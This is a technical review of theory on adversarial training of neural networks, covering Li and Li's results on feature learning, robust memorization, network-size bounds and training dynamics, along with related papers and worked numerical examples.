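In the numerical example, filters along the weak, "non-robust" feature withstand a larger spread-out attack than filters along the strong, "robust" one. Without noise, filters along the strong feature withstand the attack only if 2 − ε > 16ε, or ε < 0.118, while filters along the weak feature withstand it if 15(1 − ε) > 16ε, or ε < 0.484. The strong feature is harder to erase in any one patch, but the network adds up its responses over all patches, and the attacker can insert a false copy in each of them.

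A threshold would fix this. Suppose each filter ignored any patch in which its feature was weaker than some t between ε and α − ε. False copies of strength ε would then have no effect, and the filter would still respond to the true feature after the attack.

| Feature used by the filters | Radius withstood without a threshold | Radius withstood with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, one patch with α = 2 | 0.118 | 1 |
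| Weak, fifteen patches with β = 1 | 0.484 | 0.5 |

With thresholds, the strong feature is again the more robust one, and a robust classifier exists for any number of patches whenever α > 2ε. Li and Li's network has no bias term that could act as such a threshold. Its smoothed activation suppresses small responses, but under the density condition the cubic part doesn't suppress them enough to stop the attack from succeeding.

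The training attack also would not teach the network to resist false copies. It follows the gradient of −F_y, which contains only the true class's filters, so it weakens that class's features and adds almost nothing of any other class's. Li and Li write that their analysis extends to a loss that also includes the strongest wrong output. Even with that loss, one step would add little of the wrong class's features, because that class's filters barely respond to the unperturbed patches and the activation is almost flat at such small responses. With η̃ = d^c₀, the step would add an amount of order d^(c₀−1), up to logarithmic factors, which goes to zero as d grows.

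The account of feature learning does not depend on the disputed bound. Lemma 5.2 concerns the training attack, under which the shift from v to u follows from β < ε < α. The resulting network also resists the attack that defeats standard training by erasing the weak feature and inserting another class's. In the example, a filter with A = 1 responds to the untouched strong patch with about 1.33, while the total response of a wrong-class filter with B = 0.1 to the fifteen inserted weak features is about 0.009.

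### Stronger attacks and other networks

Li and Li suggest extending the work to deeper networks and to training attacks with several gradient steps, such as PGD. More steps could change the result qualitatively. After one step inserts a small amount of the wrong class's feature, that class's filters respond a little more, so the next step can insert more of it. A multi-step attack might therefore find the false copies that a single step misses, and the network would have to train against them.

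Training with a one-step attack does not always leave such a gap. In their work on feature purification, Allen-Zhu and Li also use a one-step attack, the fast gradient method, and prove that the resulting two-layer network has near-perfect robust accuracy against even the worst perturbation of bounded norm. Their data are structured differently, with no strong feature confined to a few patches.

Later analyses use stronger training attacks, but on data without competition between a strong and a weak feature. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* assumes that the attack exactly maximizes the loss of a two-layer network with a cubic activation. But the perturbation can only move an input along the signal in its signal patch, so it can't put false features into the other patches.

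In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) allow the training attack to change every patch. They study a simplified transformer with one softmax attention layer and a fixed linear output, and they too assume the attack finds the exact maximum. One patch carries the signal, which is μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the label, and the others contain only noise. The two signals are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖. The radius ε, which they write as τ, limits the ℓ2 change to each patch.

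Their Theorem 4.2 separates two ranges of the radius. When ε is at most of order ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, training follows nearly the same path as on clean inputs. For larger radii, up to order ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel the updates that would teach the attention layer to pick out the signal. Attention stays almost uniform, and the transformer acts like a linear model. In both ranges, given a high enough signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and enough examples, the robust training loss becomes small and the robust test error is at most

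exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − ε/‖μ‖)²),

where C is a constant. Larger radii fall outside the guarantee.

This analysis again treats the number of patches, M, as a constant, which hides how robustness shrinks as M grows. In the linear case, the learned direction is roughly μ₊ − μ₋, which has length √2·‖μ‖. The signal contributes ‖μ‖² to the score, and an attack on all M patches can remove M·ε·√2·‖μ‖. The model is therefore robust only for ε below about ‖μ‖/(√2·M). That fits the theorem if the constant in "order ‖μ‖" is small enough. The theorem has no density condition, so its guarantee can hold for a fixed number of patches. But the data contain no weak feature, so Zhang and colleagues can't show that adversarial training shifts learning away from one.

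*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) offers a closer parallel to Li and Li's contrast. It studies deep transformers with linear attention that classify from examples in their input, on data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. Theorem 3.4 shows that adversarial training can produce a transformer whose robust error approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve, across many tasks. Theorem 3.5 shows that standard training can't produce such a transformer for any positive ε, except in a simple special case. These results extend the separation between the two methods to deeper models, but linear attention lacks the curved activation that drives the two phases in Lemma 5.2.

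## How large a network must be to memorize robustly and to generalize robustly

In the previous theorem, adversarial training ends with near-zero robust test error, but real networks fit their perturbed training images and still fail on many new ones. Li and Li (2025) first study this failure by counting parameters. They prove that a network needs only moderately more parameters than a clean classifier to fit every perturbed training input, but for some data it needs exponentially many to be robust on new inputs. Both results are about which functions a network of a given size can represent, not which one training finds.

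### The definition and its three assumptions

Let D be the input dimension and N the number of training examples, with the radius ε measured in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. In the theorems, a CGRO classifier has clean test error and robust training error of o(1), which go to zero as D grows, and robust test error of Ω(1), which stays above some positive constant.

Li and Li make three assumptions about the data:

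- Bounded: every coordinate of the input stays within a fixed range.
- Separated: inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart.
- Easy to classify without an attack: some ReLU network with a number of parameters polynomial in D has clean test error o(1) but robust test error Ω(1).

The separation assumption guarantees that a robust classifier exists, since a classifier can give every point the label of the nearest class. The assumption is realistic for CIFAR-10. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a measured separation of 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, while twice the usual perturbation radius is only 0.063.

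The third assumption is stronger than it looks because it guarantees a classifier that already has two of the three CGRO properties, including high robust test error. Li and Li only have to add low robust training error while preserving the other two.

### Storing a ball around each training point

Their Lemma 4.5 does this by patching the clean classifier. Given an input X, the new classifier f_S works as follows:

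1. If X is farther than ε from every training input, return the clean classifier's output.
2. Otherwise, return the sum of the stored labels of all training inputs within distance ε.

The radius-ε balls around two training inputs with opposite labels can't overlap, because the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Every point in a ball therefore gets the right label, and the robust training error is zero. The clean test error can't rise, since any real input inside a ball belongs to the same class as the ball's center. The classifier is as vulnerable to perturbations outside the balls as it was before.

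A one-dimensional example shows all three properties. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely. Even numbers have label +1, odd numbers have label −1, and ε = 0.4. The clean classifier switches its prediction 0.1 to the right of each whole number. It classifies every input correctly, but an attacker can flip any prediction by adding 0.2.

Suppose twenty of these numbers are stored as training points. If 7 is one of them, the prediction is −1 everywhere from 6.6 to 7.4, so the switch after 7 moves from 7.1 to 7.4, out of the attacker's reach. The clean test error and robust training error are both zero, but the robust test error is 98% because the other 980 numbers remain unprotected.

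A classifier that switched halfway between the numbers would be fully robust with the same number of switches. So robustness requires no extra complexity in one dimension, and the example shows only that a CGRO classifier exists. Storing all 1,000 numbers would also remove the robust error. The lemma therefore requires the balls to leave a constant share of the vulnerable inputs unprotected, a condition Li and Li do not state. This condition is easy to satisfy when the data spread out over many dimensions, because a moderate number of small balls then covers very little.

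### About N·D extra parameters are enough

Theorem 4.4 gives the cost of this construction as poly(D) + Õ(N·D) parameters, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The proof rewrites the classifier as

f_S(X) = f_clean(X) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_clean(X)) · 1{‖X − Xᵢ‖ ≤ ε},

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. For the ℓ2 norm, a ReLU network can approximate each term in three steps:

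1. The squared distance to Xᵢ is a sum of D squares. A small ReLU network can approximate each square, with a number of weights that grows only logarithmically with the precision.
2. Two ReLU neurons approximate the indicator. Their combined output is 1 up to a distance just above ε and then falls in a straight line to 0.
3. Another small network multiplies the result by yᵢ − f_clean(X).

Repeating this for all N training points takes about N·D parameters, which is roughly the number of values in the training set. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, N·D is about 154 million.

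Li and Li treat all the balls as disjoint, but their assumption separates only balls with opposite labels. Where k balls of the same class overlap, the rewritten formula gives k·y − (k − 1)·f_clean(X), which can have the wrong sign if the clean output is large. Clipping the clean output to between −1 and 1 fixes this and takes only a few extra neurons.

### Robust generalization can require exponential size

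Theorem 4.7 gives a lower bound on the network size needed for robust generalization. For some distribution that satisfies all three assumptions, every ReLU network with fewer than exponentially many parameters in D has a robust test error above a positive constant. The idea comes from *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022), which proves the result for data that a linear classifier can separate.

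Their construction starts from a flat grid with K positions along each of the first D − 1 coordinates and the last coordinate fixed at ½. They then move each grid point off this plane by a tiny height h, choosing freely for each point whether to move it up, with label +1, or down, with label −1. A linear classifier that thresholds the last coordinate at ½ makes no mistakes on clean inputs, and the grid spacing keeps the classes well apart.

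An attacker whose radius exceeds h can push any point back onto the plane, where the last coordinate no longer reveals the label and the classifier has only the grid position to go on. A robust classifier must therefore store an arbitrary label for each of K^(D−1) positions. With K = 5 and D = 100, that is about 10⁶⁹ labels. Since h can be as small as we like, the argument works for any positive radius.

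Li and colleagues turn this into a bound on network size using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose networks with M parameters could robustly classify the grid for every choice of labels. A single architecture with about M³ parameters could represent all of them, so its VC dimension would be at least K^(D−1). But the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so M must be exponential in D. A counting argument extends the bound to networks that fail on a small share of the points.

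Li and Li generalize the construction to clean classifiers with curved boundaries. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary is flat within each linear region, and they place the grid inside one such region. They don't prove that at least one region is large enough to hold many points 2ε apart. The theorem still holds because it requires only one hard distribution, and the 2022 grid already satisfies the three assumptions.

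On this grid, however, too little data can also prevent robust generalization. If the choice of up or down is random, the training set gives no information about positions it doesn't contain. Any classifier, however large, then has an even chance of being wrong on the plane at each unseen position. With far fewer than K^(D−1) training examples, its robust test error is at least about 50%. An exponentially large network would therefore also need exponentially many examples, so the construction can't separate the effect of too few parameters from the effect of too few examples.

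### How the cost of memorization depends on the radius

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) later refined the memorization results. It measures difficulty by ρ, the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between training inputs with different labels. At ρ = 0 the network only has to fit the training points, and at ρ = 1 the perturbation balls around the closest inputs with different labels touch. The table gives the number of parameters that suffice to memorize any dataset robustly in the ℓ2 norm, omitting logarithmic factors and an extra term of order D for the input layer.

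| Range of ρ | All weights counted | Only nonzero weights counted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√D) | √N | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√D) | N·D^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) | N·D^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) |
| From there to 1 | N·D²·ρ⁴ | N·D·ρ² |

In the middle row, the network may still err on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. The last column counts only nonzero weights, so it is the column to compare with the 2022 paper, where Li and colleagues find that about N·D such weights suffice for robust memorization.

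In the first row, robustness takes no more parameters than ordinary memorization, which already needs about √N to fit N arbitrary points. But this range is very small: with CIFAR-10's N and D, it ends at ρ ≈ 0.00000007, and the middle range ends at about 0.004. In the ℓ∞ norm, CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 and the usual radius give a ρ of about 0.3.

For larger ρ, Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require a wide first layer. One such dataset has D points with label 1, each at distance 1 from the origin along its own coordinate axis, and one point with label 2 at the origin. If the first layer has m neurons, with m less than D, there is a subspace of at least D − m dimensions along which moving the input doesn't change the network's output. Some axis point lies within √(m/D) of this subspace. If ρ is greater than √(m/D), an attacker can move that point and the origin to places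 where the network gives the same output. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²·D neurons, or 25 for ρ = 0.5 and D = 100. This requirement disappears at small ratios, and *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that a width of order log N is enough for ρ up to about 1/√D.

Related work measures robustness by smoothness. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change with its input. If a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons fits N generic data points, this constant must be at least of order √(N/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Fitting the data smoothly therefore requires about one neuron per data point, and since each neuron has D input weights, the total number of weights is again about N·D. But this result is about fitting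 the training set. In discussing earlier versions of the law, Li and colleagues point out that smoothness and training error together are not the same as robust test error.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) reports that when robust memorization of a dataset is much harder than ordinary memorization, robust test accuracy has an upper bound that may be low.

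### What happens when real networks get larger

Li and Li tested the effect of size by using PGD to adversarially train networks of different widths. On MNIST they used LeNet, a small convolutional network, at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10 they used WideResNet-34 at radius 8/255 for 200 epochs. The sizes are multiples of the narrowest version, and the last column shows robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy.

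| Dataset | Size | Clean test | Robust test | Robust training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 4 and 8 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.70% | 0.4 |
| MNIST | 12 | 95.06% | 77.96% | 99.30% | 21.3 |
| MNIST | 16 | 94.85% | 83.43% | 99.50% | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.56% | 43.39% | 64.19% | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84.92% | 43.74% | 79.82% | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 85.83% | 46.25% | 97.37% | 51.1 |
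| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.05% | 50.08% | 99.57% | 49.5 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised robust training accuracy by 35 points but robust test accuracy by less than 7, as one would expect if the extra capacity went mainly into memorization. The networks also needed less capacity than the construction in Theorem 4.4. The widest has about 46 million parameters, less than a third of N·D, and the width-5 network reached 97% robust training accuracy with about a quarter as many parameters as the widest.

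With adversarial training, the three smallest LeNets gave the same answer for every image, though standard training produces an accurate classifier at these sizes. Li and Li take this failure as support for their theorems, and it does suggest that fitting perturbed digits takes more capacity than fitting clean ones. But the experiment can't distinguish a lack of capacity from an optimization failure. Clean accuracy jumps from 11% to 95% between sizes 8 and 12, which could also happen if gradient descent got stuck at a constant answer that a better training schedule would avoid.

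These results also don't test the exponential bound, because four widths of one architecture can't show exponential growth, and robust test accuracy was still rising at the largest width.

### Whether size explains the gap on real images

A worst-case bound shows that some separated dataset is hard, but it doesn't show whether photographs are. Li and Li say only that the high complexity of robust classifiers "may lead" adversarial training to a CGRO solution. The 2022 paper by Li and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that photographs are hard. It proves that if separation is the only assumption, even *clean* classification takes exponentially many parameters in the worst case. Ordinary networks classify clean images well, so images must have structure beyond separation. Li and colleagues warn that this structure might make robust classification feasible too.

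They examine one candidate, that images lie near a surface of much lower dimension k. If so, a network whose size is exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, can be robust against perturbations that stay on the surface. They cite a study that compressed MNIST images from 784 pixels to about 10 numbers. The worst-case network size is still exponential in k, but it is far smaller when k is 10 than when it is 784.

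Shi and colleagues address the exponential bound more directly. They prove that if the function to be learned is smooth enough, the classes are well separated and the radius is small, then infinitely many networks with only slightly more parameters than training examples fit the perturbed training set and still have low robust test error. By contrast, the hard grid's labels can change at every step in every direction. As with Lemma 4.5, though, they construct the good networks by hand and don't show that training finds them.

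Results with larger training sets also suggest that network size isn't the main limit on robustness. The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained became much more robust when they added generated images to its training data. Its architecture stayed the same, so a lack of capacity can't explain why its robust accuracy was lower without those images.

To see which solution gradient descent reaches, Li and Li looked for signs of f_S in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the steepest gradient of the loss around each image. Around training images, the loss was flat within the training radius and very sharp outside it. This pattern resembles a memorized ball around each training image, but a network that generalizes robustly could show it too, because training does not require flatness beyond the radius. The comparison with test images is more informative, because as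 training on CIFAR-10 went on, the loss within the radius became flatter around training images and steeper around test images.

Li and Li's second main result, which follows training on patch data, sharpens the distinction between capacity and training. A single filter along the signal would withstand the attack used in training, so a very small robust solution exists, but adversarial training still ends in memorization.

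## How adversarial training comes to memorize its perturbed training points

In the data that Li and Li use for their 2025 theorem on training, the attack shrinks the signal in every training input to almost nothing. The network first learns the signal from the unperturbed inputs, which the loss also includes, and then fits the perturbed inputs by memorizing the random noise in each one. The trained network classifies a new clean input correctly because it has learned the signal. Once an attacker shrinks that signal, the network does no better than chance, because the new input's noise differs from the noise it memorized.

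### One signal patch and an attack that nearly erases it

Each input has P patches of dimension d and a label y of +1 or −1. One patch is α·y·w*, where w* is a fixed unit vector and α is the signal strength. Every other patch is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₚ in each direction perpendicular to w*, and no component along w*. A noise patch has length about σₚ√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is α/(σₚ√d). Li and Li choose α and σₚ as powers of d that make this ratio grow with d, because at a very low ratio even clean generalization fails. Unlike their 2024 data, this data has no weak feature, so a network can use only the signal and the noise.

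The activation is max(0, z)^q. With q odd and the filters in pairs of opposite sign, the output simplifies, up to a constant factor, to

f(X) = Σᵣ Σⱼ ⟨wᵣ, X[j]⟩^q,

where X[j] is the j-th patch and the number of filters is proportional to the number of training examples, N. An odd power keeps the sign, so a patch along w* raises the output and a patch along −w* lowers it. Li and Li use a nonlinear network because earlier work had shown that linear models can generalize robustly after adversarial training.

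The training attack changes only the signal patch, and only along w*. Its radius (δ in the paper) is

ε = α·(1 − 1/(√d·polylog(d))),

where polylog(d) is a power of log d. For d = 10,000, this is more than 99% of α. The worst allowed perturbation lowers the signal from α to α − ε, which is about α/√d, and leaves the noise as it was. Li and Li restrict the attack in this way to simplify the analysis. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* keeps the restriction for another reason: if training fails even under such an idealized attack, perturbations of the noise can't be the cause.

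The loss puts weight 1 − λ on the clean inputs and weight λ on the attacked ones. The theorem excludes λ = 1, which is the usual min-max objective.

### What the theorem says about signal and noise

Li and Li track two quantities:

- learned signal, U = Σᵣ ⟨wᵣ, w*⟩^q;
- memorized noise for training example i, Vᵢ = Σᵣ Σⱼ ⟨wᵣ, yᵢXᵢ[j]⟩^q, summed over its noise patches.

The network classifies a clean training input correctly if α^q·U + Vᵢ is positive, and an attacked one if (α − ε)^q·U + Vᵢ is positive. Theorem 5.9 states that after a number of steps polynomial in d, with high probability:

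1. U is of order α^(−q).
2. Vᵢ is of order 1 for every training example.
3. The clean test error and the robust training error are both near zero.
4. The robust test error is at least ½ − o(1), so at least about one half.

The trained network is therefore a CGRO classifier. On a clean input, the signal contributes α^q·U, which is of order 1. The attack multiplies this contribution by ((α − ε)/α)^q, or about (1/√d)^q. For d = 10,000 and q = 3, this factor is (1/100)³, or one millionth, so only the memorized noise can determine the prediction on an attacked training input.

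On fresh inputs, the result depends on how strongly the network responds to noise it has never seen. The following rough estimate is not in the paper. If a filter's response to a memorized noise patch is about 1, its response to a new noise patch is about 1/√d, because two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular. Cubing this gives about one millionth for d = 10,000. The responses from N memorized examples have random signs, so their sum is about √N times larger than a single response. The table gives the orders of magnitude for N = 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

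| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training, clean | 1 | 1 |
| Training, attacked | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Fresh, clean | 1 | ±0.00001 |
| Fresh, attacked | 0.000001 | ±0.00001 |

In the last row, the noise outweighs the signal and its sign is unrelated to the label, so the prediction is wrong about half the time. The proof ends with the same argument, that the response to fresh noise is almost always larger than the remaining signal and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

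### Three phases of training

Li and Li follow u, the largest alignment of any filter with w*, and v, the largest alignment of any filter with a given noise patch of a given training example. Both start small. If ψ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a filter's alignment u with the signal by

q·η·u^(q−1) · [(1 − λ)·α^q·ψ_clean + λ·(α − ε)^q·ψ_attacked],

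where ψ_clean and ψ_attacked are averages over the clean and the attacked training inputs. Because q − 1 is even, the change is never negative, and every filter moves towards w*.

**Phase 1: the network learns the signal.** At the start both averages are about ½, and the clean inputs provide nearly all the growth. Lemma 5.11 gives the lower bound

u increases by at least order η·α^q·u^(q−1)·ψ(α^q·U),

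where ψ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z). For q = 3 the growth is quadratic in u, so the filter with the best starting alignment pulls ahead. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, u reaches order 1/α after about T₀ = 1/(η·α³·σ₀) steps. The signal then contributes order 1 on clean inputs, enough to classify them.

In Phase 2, the signal stops growing. As the network becomes confident on clean inputs, ψ_clean falls. The attacked inputs still have a loss close to that of guessing, but their gradient along w* contains the factor (α − ε)^q, which is a millionth of α^q in the example. Lemma 5.12 bounds all further growth of u by a term with this factor times the sum of ψ_attacked over the remaining steps. That sum stays limited only if something other than the signal soon reduces ψ_attacked.

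**Phase 3: the network memorizes the noise.** The attack leaves the noise patches unchanged, so a training example's noise identifies it equally well before and after the attack. Lemma 5.13 shows that v grows, up to a small error term, by about

(η·σₚ²·d/N) · ψ(Vᵢ) · v^(q−1)

per step. Here 1/N is the example's share of the gradient, and σₚ²·d is the squared length of the patch. For q = 3, the total Vᵢ reaches order 1 after about T₁ = N/(η·σ₀·σₚ³·d^(3/2)) steps. From then on, the training loss is at most of order 1/(η(t − T₁ + 1)) at step t, up to logarithmic factors, so the robust training error goes to zero.

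The ratio of the two times is T₁/T₀ = N·SNR³, so with 100 training examples and an SNR of 10, memorization takes about 100,000 times as long as learning the signal. It still happens before the network can become robust through the signal. For the signal to contribute order 1 under attack, u would have to reach about 1/(α − ε), which for d = 10,000 is about a hundred times its value at the end of phase 1. Once the network has memorized the noise, too little gradient remains for u to grow that much.

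In Allen-Zhu and Li's work on ensembles, a network similarly learns one feature and then memorizes the 10% of examples that lack it. In Li and Li's setting, the attack in effect removes the feature from every perturbed example, so the network has to memorize all of them.

### Why the clean part of the loss matters

This theorem's good clean accuracy comes from the clean inputs in the loss. With λ = 1, the α^q term disappears from the update for u, leaving only the (α − ε)^q term. In the example with d = 10,000 and q = 3, the signal would then grow a million times more slowly at the same alignment than with clean inputs. When N = 100 and the SNR is 10, memorizing the noise takes only about 100,000 times as long as learning the signal from clean inputs. The network would therefore fit its training set by memorizing noise before it had learned much of the signal, and the argument would no longer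 guarantee a low clean test error.

This limits how directly the theorem explains the runs of Rice and colleagues, who trained only on perturbed images and still reached about 86% accuracy on clean test images. The perturbed images in those runs must have contained enough signal for the network to learn to classify clean ones. The loss in TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, is closer to the theorem's because it combines a clean loss with a separate penalty for predictions that change under attack.

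### The simulation

Li and Li also trained the network on synthetic data with d = 100, two patches, α = 10, σₚ = 1 and q = 3. They used 20 training examples, 10 filters, λ = 0.9 and an ℓ2 radius of 10, and trained for 100 steps. They measured robust accuracy with a standard PGD attack.

| Accuracy | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 98.5% |
| Robust | 100% | 17.5% |

In the learning curves, the signal grows first and levels off, and then the noise terms grow, as in the lemmas. The phases are much closer together than in the theorem's limit because the SNR is about 1, so N·SNR³ is only 20. The signal also grows from only the 10% of the loss that comes from clean inputs, which reduces the ratio to about 2.

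The radius in the simulation equals α, whereas the theorem requires it to be slightly smaller. An attacker can therefore erase the signal, leaving only noise that is unrelated to the label. No classifier can then be right on more than half of fresh inputs, so the low robust test accuracy doesn't show that training failed to find a robust solution. A radius of about 9 would have matched the theorem better, since α/√d is 1 for these values. The perfect robust training accuracy is more informative because it shows that the network fitted the training points even under an attack that could remove their signal.

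A robust test accuracy of 17.5% is also too low for an attack confined to the signal patch. At this radius, such an attack can at most erase the signal, which would leave about 50% of predictions correct. PGD must also have changed the noise patch, for example by inserting a false signal there. It could lower the true signal from 10 to 6 and add −y·w* to the noise patch with strength 9.2, which together would use up the Euclidean radius of 10. With q = 3, the true signal's contribution would then be proportional to 6³ = 216 and the false signal's to −9.2³ ≈ −780, so the prediction would flip unless the noise response is large.

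### Whether the two classes are separated

Li and Li write that their classes satisfy the separation assumption from their results on network size, which requires inputs of opposite classes to be more than 2ε apart. Their reason is that ε is less than α. This reasoning is correct when two inputs have their signals in the same patch, because the signals αw* and −αw* are then 2α apart.

The definition of the data allows the signal to be in any patch, however, and doesn't specify how its position is chosen. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which uses the same kind of data, draws the position uniformly. Without noise, two opposite-class inputs with signals in different patches look like this in the two patches concerned:

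- (αw*, 0) for label +1;
- (0, −αw*) for label −1.

The two inputs differ by a vector of length α in each of their two patches, so the Euclidean distance between them is √2·α, or about 1.41α. Noise adds little to this distance in the theorem's limit, where the signal is much stronger than the noise. The classes are not separated, because the distance is less than twice the perturbation radius, which is nearly 2α. The midpoint between the inputs is only about 0.71α from each, which is within the radius of both, so no classifier can be robust on both inputs, as in the 2024 simulation.

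If the position is uniform, almost every input can be paired with an opposite-class input in this way. Every classifier then has a robust test error of at least about one half against an attacker who can use the whole Euclidean ball, the same bound as in the theorem. The same pairing works within a large training set, so the robust training error couldn't be near zero either. In the simulation, the noise is as long as the signal, so such pairs are about √398 ≈ 19.95 apart, just under twice the radius of 10. Slightly more than half of them are too close together for any classifier to be robust on both inputs.

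Always placing the signal in one known patch would separate the classes, but it wouldn't make this network robust to the whole ball because, as in the 2024 model, an attacker can insert a false signal. Halving the true signal and adding −(α/2)·y·w* to another patch also takes a perturbation of size about 0.71α, and the two contributions then cancel exactly, apart from noise.

### The attack for which the theorem is informative

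The appendix resolves part of the problem, because its proof uses the confined attack, which can change only the signal, for both the training error and the test error. Li and Li derive the low robust training error from the adversarial training loss under this attack. To bound the robust test error from below, they apply the same attack to fresh inputs and show that it already succeeds about half the time. A stronger attack could only raise the test error, but it would invalidate the claim about the training error.

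Against the confined attack, a robust classifier does exist. It predicts the sign of

Σⱼ ⟨w*, X[j]⟩.

The noise patches are perpendicular to w*, so they contribute zero. The signal patch contributes y·(α − ε) after the worst perturbation, which still has the sign of the label. This classifier never makes a mistake, and a single filter along w* can represent it, so the theorem is not vacuous under this reading. But this reading requires the attacker to perturb only along w* and leave the noise unchanged, whereas PGD on real images can change every pixel.

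### How close the radius must be to the signal strength

The estimate in the earlier table also shows why Li and Li set the radius so close to α. Suppose an attacker used ε = 0.9α against the same trained network, again with d = 10,000 and q = 3. The signal would contribute about 0.1³ = 0.001 on an attacked input. Fresh noise contributes about √N millionths, so matching the signal would take around a million memorized examples. With far fewer, the network would classify almost all fresh inputs correctly under this attack, even though it had memorized its training set. Memorization therefore causes high robust test error here only because the attack reduces the signal to the level of fresh noise.

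The conditions on α and σₚ also need an upper limit that Li and Li don't state. Their Assumption 5.7 sets α = d^a and σₚ = d^(−b), with a and b between 0 and 1 and a + b greater than ½. With a = b = 0.9, the attacked signal has strength about d^0.4 and a noise patch has length about d^(−0.4), so the signal is still far stronger than the noise. The growth rates in the lemmas then imply that the network would learn the signal well enough to resist the attack long before it memorized any noise. One step of the proof rules out such cases by taking (α − ε)³ to be much smaller than σₚ²·d, but this doesn't follow from Assumption 5.7. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds only for a narrower range of signal strengths, in which the signal dominates the noise on clean inputs but not on attacked ones.

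### Similar timing on CIFAR-10

Experiments on real images show a similar order of events. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then followed the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest.

When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of adversarial training, robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall quickly. Both changes were larger at larger perturbation radii. Accuracy on the easy images didn't change. In standard training, test accuracy fell only slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training fits hard images by memorizing them.

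The timing alone doesn't prove that fitting the hard images causes the fall, because the lower learning rate affects everything the network learns. Lee and colleagues also removed hard images from the training set after 100 epochs, and test accuracy improved under both training methods. Robust accuracy after adversarial training rose more than clean accuracy after standard training. These results are stronger evidence that fitting the hard images does harm.

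A linear classifier illustrates the role of the radius. When an attack perturbs an easy input, one far from the decision boundary, the classifier stays confident, so the gradient stays small. The same attack on a hard input, one near the boundary, raises the gradient much more. Consistent with this, the average prediction error on CIFAR-10 rose sharply for hard images but only a little for easy ones as the radius grew from 0 to 8/255.

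Li and Li's theorem only partly matches what happens on CIFAR-10. In their data every example has an equally strong signal and the network memorizes all of them, whereas on CIFAR-10 the late fitting happens mostly on the hard images. This pattern is closer to the one in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, where memorization starts from examples whose feature the network cannot represent, and a network trained without such examples generalizes robustly.

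Li and Li also relate robust overfitting to the steepness of the loss around new images. Their Theorem B.1 bounds the robust test loss by the robust training loss plus a term of order

N^(−1/(D+2)) · G,

where D is the input dimension and G is the steepest gradient of the loss within the radius, averaged over fresh inputs. For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and D = 3,072, the factor in front of G is about 0.996, so the number of examples hardly tightens the bound. It is useful only if the loss is flat around new images as well as around the training images. On CIFAR-10, the robust generalization gap grew along with G during adversarial training.

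## Fragile networks without a separate class of non-robust features

In Li and Li's 2024 model, standard training makes a network fragile by learning a weak feature before a strong one. But a network can also become fragile when every feature in the data is robust. If a neuron responds to the sum of many robust features, a perturbation that changes each of them slightly can reverse the sign of the total. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard training builds such neurons on clustered data, even though a robust two-layer network exists.

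### Why a sum of robust features is fragile

Suppose the inputs form k clusters, half with label +1 and half with label −1. The class "animal", for example, might contain one cluster of cats and another of horses. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ are orthogonal and have length R. Each centre is a robust feature, because an attacker has to move an input a distance R to erase it.

One accurate classifier takes the inner product of the input with the signed sum Σ yⱼμⱼ and predicts its sign. Since the centres are orthogonal, the sum has length R√k, and its inner product with each centre μⱼ is yⱼR². Every centre therefore lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, at a distance of

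R² / (R√k) = R/√k.

With k = 100, this is one tenth of R. To cross the boundary from a positive cluster, the attacker lowers the input's component along each of the 50 positive centres by R/100 and raises it by the same amount along each of the 50 negative centres.

A classifier that picks the nearest centre is much more robust. Centres of opposite classes are √2·R apart, so it withstands perturbations up to half that distance, about 0.71R, which is the most any classifier can achieve. The table compares four classifiers on noiseless inputs.

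| Classifier | Radius withstood | With k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron per class, along the average of its centres | R/√k | 0.10R |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no threshold | R/√(1 + k/2) | 0.14R |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, active only above R/2 | R/2 | 0.50R |
| Nearest centre | R/√2 | 0.71R |

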